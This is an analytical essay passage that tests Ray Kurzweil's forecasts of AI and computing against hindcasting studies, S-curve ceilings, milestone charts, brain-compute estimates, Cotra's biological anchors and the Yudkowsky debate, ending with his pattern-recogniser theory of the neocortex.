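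The formula was tested on 53 technologies, with more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew much as predicted as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. Correcting for this raises the typical error in the example to a factor of 5.5, or 4.9 years.

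One can use the corrected formula to judge Kurzweil's projection of computing power. Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for memory chips, so 0.3 is a reasonable value for computing. With that value and 20 years of data, a forecast made in 2000 for 2023 should typically miss by a factor of about 17. If Kurzweil had extended his 2000 level at the growth rate his curve had reached by then, he would have overshot the best machine on his own later chart by a factor of 11 and Nvidia's H100 at 8 bits by a factor of 21. Both are ordinary misses by the formula. His actual curve, which bends upward, overshot them by factors of about 80 and 160. The constant-rate forecast would have reached his original brain estimate around 2028, give or take six years.

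This is good evidence for extending trends over a decade or two, but it comes from favourable cases. The study began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. The selection used each technology's whole history, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Even among the remaining technologies, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be a little slower than forecast.

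The formula also assumes that μ stays constant. The measured errors partly allow for breaks in trend, because the sample contains some, but they don't account for kinds of break that never occurred in those decades, such as a physical limit or a war that closes the main chip factories. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept that trends in computing power have predictive value, but recommend monitoring that can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends.

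### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Critics of Kurzweil most often expect the regime to change because growth is approaching a ceiling. The table adds two higher ceilings to the earlier example, in which a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every two years.

| Years from now | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 32.0 |
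| 20 | 506 | 929 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 970 | 7,662 | 31,728 |

A thousandfold difference in the ceiling changes the value after ten years by 3%. Random yearly shocks in the price of computer hardware are about ten times as large.

Better measurements would not necessarily help. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the general S-curve as

growth per year = k × H(y) × y

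where k is the initial growth rate and H is a brake that starts at 1 (no braking) and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic curve the brake comes on gradually from the start, so perfect data would reveal the ceiling. But a technology might meet no resistance at all until it is halfway there. Its curve is then exactly exponential up to that point, and even endless, error-free data from the early period would fit every higher ceiling equally well.

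The authors also simulated the easier case, in which the curve really is logistic. They took five noisy points from before the midpoint of a curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88. The method assumed that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, so a guess made with no data would have averaged exactly 1, the true value.

Fitted S-curves tend to flatten too soon. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, explains that fitting programs usually choose a ceiling as early and as low as the data allow. M. King Hubbert correctly predicted in 1956 that US oil production would peak around 1970, but he expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and it kept rising. A July 2020 paper estimated that COVID-19 infections would eventually total 14 million, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher.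 Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets resistance early.

### Modis's S-curves and Kurzweil's chain

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis argues that every natural growth process follows an S-curve, and that a process below about 10% of its ceiling is too small to have a serious effect on society. The technologies Kurzweil writes about already have serious effects, so by this argument they must have passed roughly 10%. Modis concludes from oil production, transistor counts and world population that a trend can grow at most 14-fold once it begins to have a serious effect on society.

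Computing is a counterexample to this rule. Banks and airlines already depended on computers by 1985, yet price-performance improved about two-million-fold between then and 2006, according to Nordhaus's figures.

Modis also made forecasts with dates. In one that succeeded, he fitted a curve to data up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS would account for at most 2.3% of all US deaths. The share levelled off near there in the mid-1990s. Other forecasts were far too low. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% in ten years, and to pause before growing again. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online, so the share outside the US and EU must have been above 33%.

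Modis also expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold from their level around 2012. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion, although it is a different kind of chip. One would expect these errors from a method biased towards low ceilings. Modis knew of the bias and had recommended making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling.

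Kurzweil replies that new technologies take over as old ones reach such ceilings, and that the whole chain of technologies won't reach its limit until after the singularity. Modis answers that the chain forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. For instance, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and then there were none left to find. Modis adds that chains have slow periods about as long as the fast ones. He expected microchips to be in a slow period until about 2030, but the price-performance of AI chips has kept doubling roughly every two years.

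To make his reply testable, Kurzweil would have to say in advance what he is measuring, how fast it should grow, and how long a slowdown would have to last to count as evidence against his forecast. He did much of this in 2001, but neither his growth curve for hardware nor his prediction about nanotubes has proved correct.

A looser version would predict only that the long-run straight line continues. A natural test would reject this claim if hardware fell short by more than twice the typical error given by Farmer and Lafond's formula. For a 23-year forecast with the values used above, the shortfall would have to exceed a factor of about 300. Such a test would allow Kurzweil's forecast to miss by a wide margin, and it would take decades to detect a real slowdown.

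One could test the general rule sooner by listing past technologies that neared a limit and counting how many were followed by a successor that restored the old growth rate. The list would have to include technologies that stalled. A chart of the fastest computer of each era is not enough, because it covers only one case, in which successors did arrive.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil believes that acceleration began long before computing, and *The Singularity Is Near* supports this with a chart of major events since life began. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Life took billions of years to produce complex animals, but the computer came only a few centuries after the printing press.

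*Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* describes how Modis chose the events for one list in 2002 by combining twelve sources with a list of his own. Critics charged that list-makers include too many recent events, because people know the recent past best. In reply, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same pattern.

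Using fifteen lists reduces the effect of one compiler's eccentric choices, but not of a bias that all the compilers share, and they all looked back from about the same date. Suppose someone lists five events for each tenfold step into the past, such as five between 10 and 100 years ago and five between 100 and 1,000 years ago. The gaps between events then shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. Someone who followed the same rule in the year 1000 would have found history accelerating towards that year.

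The historian Andrey Korotayev found almost exactly this pattern when he re-analysed the data. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fits a simple formula to the list that Modis and Kurzweil used. His slides for *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017) give it as

milestones per year = 2.054 / x^1.003

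where x is the number of years before 2029. The fit is remarkably close (R² = 0.9989, where 1 is perfect). But an exponent of almost exactly 1 means the same number of events, about 4.7, for every tenfold step back from 2029. Real acceleration would produce such a curve, and so would a list-maker whose attention fades steadily with distance.

The date in the formula is little help in choosing between the two explanations. Moving it from 2029 to 2002, the year Modis published his list, noticeably shifts only the last few points. Estimates of the date also vary with the list and the method. For a similar list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, one calculation gave 2004 and Korotayev's gave 2027.

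In 2029 the formula gives infinitely many milestones per year, which cannot happen. Korotayev (2022) therefore treats that year as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will begin a long slowdown. Kurzweil drew nearly the opposite forecast from much the same data. The slowdown is also only an interpretation, since the formula cannot describe what happens after 2029. For the years before then, it predicts roughly three milestones in the twentieth century and between four and five from 2001 to the end of 2025. To confirm this, one would have to name four or five developments from the latter period that rank with writing or the printing press.

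Kurzweil does not use the chart to predict dates. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended its line into the future, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). He said the only point of such charts was to show that change had accelerated. He allows forecasts only from charts with an ordinary time axis, such as price-performance by year. The milestones therefore do not support the 2029 forecast, and they are weak evidence even for acceleration, because the perspective of the people who compiled them could produce the whole pattern.

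### A trend is not a law

The philosopher Karl Popper raised a more general objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Unlike a law of nature, which holds wherever its conditions are met, a trend describes a particular period of history and lasts only as long as the circumstances that produced it. A population that has grown for centuries can stop growing within a decade. Popper accused believers in historical laws of treating trends as unconditional. He also argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it.

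Moore's law is a trend by this standard. The economist Arnold Kling summarises a critique by Ilkka Tuomi, who says that strictly speaking no such law exists and that writers stretch the idea far beyond the evidence. Kurzweil makes a stronger claim for his law of accelerating returns, which he presents as a general feature of evolution.

The best reply is that a forecaster can use records of similar cases instead of a law. An insurer has no law for predicting when a customer will die, but can set prices using records of many similar people. Hindcasting provides comparable records for technologies. It also partly answers Popper's point about discoveries, because one can forecast the cost of a transistor without knowing which inventions will lower it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about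 how technology changes. Records can settle at least part of that disagreement when the forecast is for a product's price ten years ahead.

This reply weakens Kurzweil's argument, because an insurer's tables work for customers who resemble earlier ones, and the record of 53 technologies contains nothing that resembles the arrival of human-level AI. The record does support a forecast of computing costs, within a wide margin, for about twenty years. Under this reply, forecasters must still meet Popper's main demand and say which circumstances have to last. Kurzweil agreed in 2006 that anyone who extends an exponential must check that technologies to sustain it are available and "will not saturate".

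### What has to keep growing

One of those circumstances is research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb start from the identity

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

For decades, the density of transistors on chips grew at a roughly constant rate of about 35% a year, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Research productivity has fallen in farming and medicine too. By one estimate, research effort across the US economy has to double every 13 years just to keep growth per person steady.

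The straight line on the chart therefore depended on a steep rise in research effort, which the chart did not show. Kurzweil's model assumes that better computers keep speeding up the search for further improvements, but here the problems grew harder about as fast as the effort grew. The finding implies that progress will slow if research effort stops rising, unless something such as AI that can do research makes each researcher more productive or takes over the work.

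Demand for computing also matters, because someone has to pay for that effort. In *Singularity draft review*, a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book posted under the name John Q, Quiggin asked what happens to the wider economy as computing keeps getting cheaper. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much computing whenever the price halves, and spending stays the same. If it is 1.2, spending rises by 15% with each halving and quadruples after ten halvings. If it is 0.8, spending falls by 13% with each halving and drops to a quarter of its original level after ten.

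If the elasticity is above 1, computing takes a growing share of the economy, and overall growth rises towards the growth rate of computing itself. Quiggin pointed to communications, where productivity growth jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990, once the work became digital. If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free and contributes less and less to growth, while the rest of the economy carries on as before. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because only a value very close to 1 gives the familiar steady growth.

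He suggested that demand might stay near that edge because, in problems like weather forecasting, each equal improvement may take several times more computing than the last. Exponentially cheaper machines would then bring only steady progress. In 2005 he estimated the elasticity at a little above 1. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he thought a burst of very fast growth was likely enough to be worth planning for.

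Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 and again in November, with a new introduction about spending on AI data centres. In the introduction to *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) contrasts a future in which superintelligent agents take over the economy with one in which AI transforms a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves others largely untouched. He finds the second "a bit more plausible", though he says nobody can tell for sure. In that case, he expects investors to lose most of the money they have put into data centres and construction to stop abruptly. Chipmakers would then have less revenue to spend on research just as each further improvement required more research. The price-performance trend would probably slow even if better chips were still physically possible.

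## How much computing the brain is worth

Brain-equivalent computation is the number of operations per second that a computer with the right software would need to do what a brain does. Researchers have to estimate it because neurons do not execute instructions that anyone can count. They have counted the brain's connections, compared a small piece of the brain with a program that does the same job, and calculated how much computation a detailed simulation would need. Their estimates run from about 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, with a few far higher.

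### Counting connections

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each synapse, or connection between two neurons, passes the signal on with its own strength, much as an artificial neural network multiplies an input by a weight. Kurzweil therefore places most of the brain's calculation in the connections, and his 2001 estimate assumes each one performs 200 calculations per second. He called the result, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for the whole brain, "conservatively high".

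Kurzweil's figure is high mainly because it uses a rate of 200 per second, which is close to the fastest an ordinary neuron can fire. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. That gives a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 spikes per second, which is 10 to 2,000 times below Kurzweil's figure. Each spike counts as a single multiplication if a connection is just a weight, but as more operations if the connection's chemistry and timing matter. Allowing up to a hundred operations per spike gives a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

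Kurzweil has lowered his estimate twice. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he used 10^16, the cautious end of a range based partly on simulations of particular brain regions, such as those that process sound. He gave a separate figure of 10^19 for copying a particular person's mind. By the 2024 book he was using 10^14, mainly because neurons fire about once a second or less on average. Replacing the 200 in his original multiplication with 1 gives exactly 10^14. The new figure is better supported than the old one, though it also makes his 2023 hardware date easier to meet.

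### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, rather than on what each connection computes. The retina detects edges and motion, as robot vision programs do. He estimated that it handles about a million image points ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it takes 10^14 instructions per second. In his 1988 book, he had used the same approach and arrived at 10^13.

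This method has the considerable advantage of starting from a program that does a real task. But it assumes that vision programs do everything useful the retina does, and that the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina. Scaling by the number of neurons or connections instead of by volume gives different estimates, and Carlsmith's versions of the retina estimate range from 10^12 to 10^15.

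Moravec checked his figure against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated it as equivalent to 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. He had no independent way to measure that fraction, so he could have reconciled almost any result with his figure. The computing power needed to play chess well also depends heavily on software. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament at grandmaster level while running on a mobile phone. It examined about 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

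### Simulating the brain in detail

The highest estimates are of the computing power needed to copy a brain without understanding it. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimate this for increasing levels of detail. A network of simple spiking neurons needs about 10^18 operations per second. Dividing each neuron into many small electrical compartments raises this to 10^22, and adding the cell's chemistry raises it to 10^25. Tracking individual molecules would take 10^43.

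Kurzweil would say that these figures measure the wrong thing, because he thinks most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and doesn't process information. That is probably right, but engineers can leave out detail only after learning which details are unimportant. The low hardware estimates therefore depend on some success in understanding how the brain processes information, so the four steps of the forecast are less independent than they appear.

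Carlsmith compared these approaches and added two more, one based on how much information moves around the brain and one based on energy. Erasing a bit of information at body temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. He consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) are enough to match the brain's performance. He thought it less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s are needed.

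### What the range does to the date

We can now test Kurzweil's defence that large errors in estimating the brain's computing power barely move the date. A tenfold error shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, which take about 3 years if price-performance doubles every year and about 8 if it doubles every two and a half years. The table gives the year when $1,000 would buy enough computing to match each estimate, starting from the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, which delivers about 1.8 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second per $1,000.

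| Estimate | Operations per second | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, 1988 | 10^13 | already passed | already passed |
| Retina, 1998; Kurzweil, 2024 | 10^14 | already passed | already passed |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 | 2028 | 2032 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | 2032 | 2042 |
| Simulation, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2038 | 2057 |
| Simulation, electrical compartments | 10^22 | 2051 | 2090 |
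| Simulation, cell chemistry | 10^25 | 2061 | 2115 |

The defence works fairly well if one accepts an estimate near the middle of the range and expects yearly doublings. Carlsmith's figure and Kurzweil's original one then give dates only four years apart. At the slower pace, the dates are ten years apart, and the full range from 10^13 to 10^25 spans a century. AI chips have recently doubled in price-performance every 1.7 years, so each factor of ten in the estimate shifts the date by five to six years, which lies between the values in the two columns.

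The table also shows that the hardware date can establish little by itself. On the two lowest estimates, $1,000 already buys computing power equal to a brain's. Supercomputers reached that level much earlier. IBM's Sequoia reached a peak of about 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2012, two years later than Kurzweil had predicted, and nobody could make it think like a person.

### Running a mind and training one

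Part of the reason is that running a mind takes far less computing than producing one. An adult brain already contains what it has learned. A neural network starts with more or less random parameters (numbers such as the connection weights), and training adjusts them over an enormous number of examples. The computing needed for training is therefore measured as a total number of operations (FLOP), not a speed (FLOP/s).

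The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took far more computing to train than to run. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At human reading speed, about three tokens a second, that is about 3,000 years of reading. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as just processing it, so a computer just fast enough to run GPT-3 at a human reading pace would need nearly 10,000 years to train it. Knowing when a single machine would reach that speed would therefore have been almost no help in predicting when OpenAI could build GPT-3.

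Kurzweil could answer that he proposes to copy the brain's finished design, so he would not have to search for one. This would save a great deal of training if it worked, though his machines would still have to learn, as children do. But developers have instead searched for a design through training, so the threshold for them is the amount of computing that training requires.

### The biological anchors

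*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, builds a forecast of transformative AI (TAI) around that threshold. It estimates when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This standard differs from human-level AI, although the report uses the human brain to estimate what such a model would need.

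For its main estimates, the report uses

training FLOP = F × H × D

where F is the computing the model uses per subjective second (the time in which a person would take in the same amount of data), H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and D is the number of data points. The horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, the answer arrives at once. When it has to learn how to pick up a new job over several months, each attempt might last that long.

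Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, on the grounds that engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, so F is 10^16 FLOP/s. Judging from existing networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The number of training data points grows with the number of parameters, but a little more slowly. With a horizon of about nine hours (3 × 10^4 seconds), the report's typical figure of 3 × 10^34 FLOP corresponds to roughly 10^14 data points.

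The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, so she split this approach into three hypotheses and added three others:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 operations. Cotra raised this a thousandfold because machines need far more data than children do and lack whatever evolution has built into a newborn's brain.
- **Genome.** The model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, but needs a horizon of years.
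- **Evolution.** Training has to repeat all the computing that nervous systems have done since they first evolved. Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals alive at a time and 10^4 FLOP/s each, about the level of a tiny worm.

| Anchor | Typical training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
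| Medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (hours to decades) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10^28 rather than 10^27 because Cotra also ruled out amounts of computing that companies had already used, and gave less probability to amounts they could easily have bought. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had taken about 10^23 FLOP and a million dollars to train. If a little more were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would have paid for it. The thousandfold adjustment also proved necessary, because in 2022 Google trained its language model PaLM with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than her estimate for a human lifetime, and PaLM was far below human level.

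These totals assume the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also projected that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. According to Epoch AI, the resulting probability of transformative AI is 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded 2052 to 2050.

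An error in the brain figure has a larger effect when the estimate moves from running a model to training it. Cotra found that a tenfold change in F changes the training requirement by a factor of about a hundred, because a model that runs on ten times as much computing also has about ten times as many parameters and needs more data to set them. Under her assumptions for the years after 2025, the effective computing that developers can afford grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so a tenfold error about the brain moves the date by about five years.

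### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the late 1990s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph the available computing power but not researchers' knowledge, and they know almost nothing about the computing required at each level. He adds that the brain shows how much computing one design uses, and that the first human-level AI will have a different design.

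He compares computation to energy. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He thinks AI systems will differ from brains as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy.

The comparison with the brain's 20 watts is only partly fair. Two machines running the same program can differ a thousandfold in the energy they use, but the number of operations depends mostly on the program. An estimate of the brain's computing would therefore be informative if brains and AI systems solved problems in similar ways. Whether they do is an open question that the 20-watt comparison does not settle. Smaller brains offer another test of the link between computing and ability. Cotra says her framework implies that the models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought did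 not obviously conflict with the evidence. Yudkowsky uses the same kind of test against the link, saying that if matching the brain's computing were enough, supercomputers should match the vision and agility of spiders better than they do. Neither comparison is precise enough to decide much.

Yudkowsky is more convincing when he says that such estimates predictably err on the high side. Researchers keep finding methods that need less computing and rarely forget them, so an estimate based on current methods will tend to overstate what is needed later. Open Philanthropy could reply that Cotra had already included algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady rate could describe it. He calculated that if algorithms had been improving at the report's pace since 2006, researchers with 2006 techniques and about fifty times as much computing should have been able to reproduce any deep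 learning result from 2021. He thought this absurd, because some results had needed new ideas that no plausible amount of computing could have replaced.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report is more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. If training an enormous model by brute force with known methods becomes affordable by some year, human-level AI should probably arrive by then, since any cheaper method researchers find would only bring the date forward. This answers the objection that the first successful system will have a different design. It also weakens the forecast considerably, because a rough latest date is much less informative than most readers took the 2050 figure to be.

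### What happened to the inputs

Scott Alexander, a blogger who had reviewed the dispute in 2022, compared the report's forecasts with what had happened since in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on a 2025 check in which John Crox used data from Epoch AI to test a later model that Tom Davidson had built on Cotra's. Cotra had been close on the price of computing and on companies' willingness to pay for it, which is impressive for a forecast made before the boom in data centres. She did not account for developers also training models for longer. Her largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, when Epoch AI's figure is about 200%, or a tripling. She had said in the report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

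Over six years, efficiency grows about 5-fold at 30% a year and about 730-fold if it triples every year. Efficiency gains, more spending, and cheaper, longer runs together multiplied effective training computation by 10.7 each year. When Crox put these rates into Davidson's model, its forecast for human-level AI moved from the 2040s to about 2030. Cotra had already moved her middle estimate forward to 2040 in 2022.

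Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Six and a half years of growth at the same rate, 10.7 times a year, gives the equivalent of about 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms at the end of 2026. That is more than the lifetime anchor and about a twentieth of the short-horizon anchor. If the pace continued, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in early 2028, the medium-horizon anchor in 2031 and the evolution anchor in 2038, though spending is unlikely to grow fast enough until then.

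It is harder to say whether the anchors themselves were right. Alexander thinks they match how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go, but he allows that this may be luck. He also argues that the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and still fall short of human level. This confuses the length of the tasks a trained model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience behind each training signal. Systems that learned mostly by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, now complete work that takes people hours. If anything, this supports the possibility she raised that short-horizon learning would account for most of the computing required.

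On the dispute with Yudkowsky, Alexander finds that no new paradigm has overturned the link between computing and capability. The closest candidate is the practice, since 2024, of letting models compute for longer before they answer, which he thinks is too small a change to have spoiled the forecast. This practice does expose a gap in the report's method, which measures a system only by its training, because the same trained model can now do better or worse depending on how much computing it gets afterwards. Alexander says Yudkowsky was right that human-level AI would probably come before 2050, although the main cause so far has been faster progress within deep learning, not the replacement for it that Yudkowsky expected.

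These results also bear on Kurzweil's defence. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^13. Developers would cross that gap in under 13 years at growth of 10.7 times a year, but would take 34 years at the 2.4 times a year implied by Cotra's assumptions. The growth rate affected the forecast date more than the biological threshold did, although Cotra devoted most of her effort to the threshold.

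## How a hierarchy of pattern recognisers is supposed to work

A computer as fast as the brain still needs a program, and Kurzweil's proposal is his 2012 pattern recognition theory of mind. It describes the neocortex as a hierarchy of similar recognisers. Each one recognises a single pattern and passes its output to recognisers for larger patterns. Most of these ideas are older than Kurzweil's book, and the oldest come from experiments on cats in the 1950s.

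### Where the idea came from

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex that did not respond to the spots of light they showed the animal. The cell suddenly fired rapidly as they moved a glass slide into their projecting instrument (Haueis, 2016, *The life of the cortical column*). It was responding to the thin shadow of the slide's edge, and only when the edge lay at a certain angle.

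Hubel and Wiesel distinguished two kinds of cell. A simple cell fires when a bar or edge at a particular angle appears in a particular place. A complex cell also prefers one angle, but the edge can lie anywhere in a small region. To explain this, they proposed in 1962 that a simple cell collects signals from several cells that each respond to a spot of light, with the spots in a row. A complex cell would then collect signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in different places.

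A simple cell works roughly like a logical AND because it needs most of its inputs at once, while a complex cell works like an OR because any one input is enough to activate it. The AND step combines smaller patterns into larger ones, and the OR step keeps a pattern recognisable when it moves. Hubel and Wiesel inferred this wiring from how the cells responded, without tracing the connections.

The idea that one design repeats across the cortex comes from Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he lowered electrodes straight down through the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch, and found that the cells along each path mostly responded to the same kind of touch at the same spot on the body. He concluded that the cortex contains vertical columns of cells, each at most half a millimetre wide. In 1978 he proposed that the same basic circuit repeats across the entire neocortex. On this view, the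 areas for vision and sound process their inputs in the same way, and they have different functions because those inputs come from different places.

In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned Hubel and Wiesel's scheme into a program, the neocognitron, which alternates layers of AND-like and OR-like units. It learned without labels to recognise simple characters, even when their position changed. But signals travelled only upwards, from the image to the answer, so the program could not use the surrounding word to help it recognise a letter.

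Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the company that made the PalmPilot hand-held computer, added prediction. In *On Intelligence* (2004), he argued that the cortex stores sequences and constantly uses them to predict what comes next. Dileep George put this into mathematical form, and *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) describes the resulting model, Hierarchical Temporal Memory. Each unit stores combinations of inputs that occur together and the order in which they tend to follow one another. It sends the probability of each stored sequence to the level above, which sends back how probable each one is in the wider context. Higher units cover larger areas and change more slowly. In one simulation, George and Hawkins used the downward signals to reproduce an illusion in which people see edges that are not in the picture.

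The psychologist Gary Marcus thought Kurzweil's theory added little to this work. In *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*, Marcus (2012) compares the theory to the neocognitron and finds it even closer to Hawkins's system. Kurzweil replied that his recognisers also store the expected size of each input and how much that size varies. The difference is smaller than he suggests, because George and Hawkins also assume that the cortex stores how long each element of a sequence lasts, as it would have to for the notes of a tune.

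### Inside one recogniser

Wadhawan (2014), in *Kurzweil's Pattern-Recognition Theory of Mind*, gives the calculation behind the 300 million:

500,000 columns × 60,000 neurons per column ÷ 100 neurons per recogniser = 300 million

Kurzweil told a TED audience that he had "actually counted these modules" (*Ray Kurzweil on Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking (Full Transcript)*), but the total depends on his estimate that each recogniser contains about 100 neurons. If each contained 1,000, there would be 30 million recognisers rather than 300 million. He also says that neighbouring recognisers interweave and have no physical boundaries, so nobody could count them under a microscope.

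A recogniser receives signals through fibres called dendrites and sends its output along another fibre, the axon. Its inputs have a fixed order. Kurzweil treats every pattern, even a face, as a one-dimensional list, and he cites the difficulty of reciting the alphabet backwards as evidence that memory works this way. Wadhawan (2014) quotes his summary of the theory, in which a recogniser stores three numbers for each input:

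- **Importance:** how much the input counts towards the pattern.
- **Expected size:** for example, the length of a stroke or the duration of a sound.
- **Variability of size:** how far the input usually departs from the expected size.

Size can distinguish two patterns with the same parts. A handwritten *n* and *h* differ mainly in the height of the left-hand stroke, so a recogniser that ignored size would confuse them.

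The recogniser uses these numbers and the strength of the incoming signals to compute the probability that its pattern is present. If the probability passes a threshold, the axon fires, even if an input or two is missing. The signal goes to every higher-level recogniser that uses the pattern. Signals also travel down the hierarchy, and those travelling in either direction can make a recogniser more likely to fire or inhibit it.

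| Direction | Effect on the receiving recogniser | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Encourages | A crossbar is evidence for the letter A |
| Up | Inhibits | A curved stroke is evidence against the letter E |
| Down | Encourages, by lowering the threshold | After A, P, P, L, an E is likely |
| Down | Inhibits | On a page of figures, a circle is probably not the letter O |

### Reading the word APPLE

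In Kurzweil's example, the lowest-level recognisers fire for horizontal, vertical, diagonal and curved strokes. Two diagonals and a crossbar activate a recogniser for the letter A. Its axon connects to the recognisers for all the words that contain an A, so those words can share one description of the letter. The APPLE recogniser fires when its inputs arrive in the order A, P, P, L, E.

Kurzweil thinks the brain keeps many copies of important patterns, most of them slightly different. It might store a loved one's face thousands of times, in different lighting and with different expressions. It would also have many recognisers for the letter E, any of which could supply the last input to the recogniser for APPLE. These variants play the same OR-like role as Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells. They are, along with the size parameters, a large part of his explanation of how people recognise distorted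 patterns.

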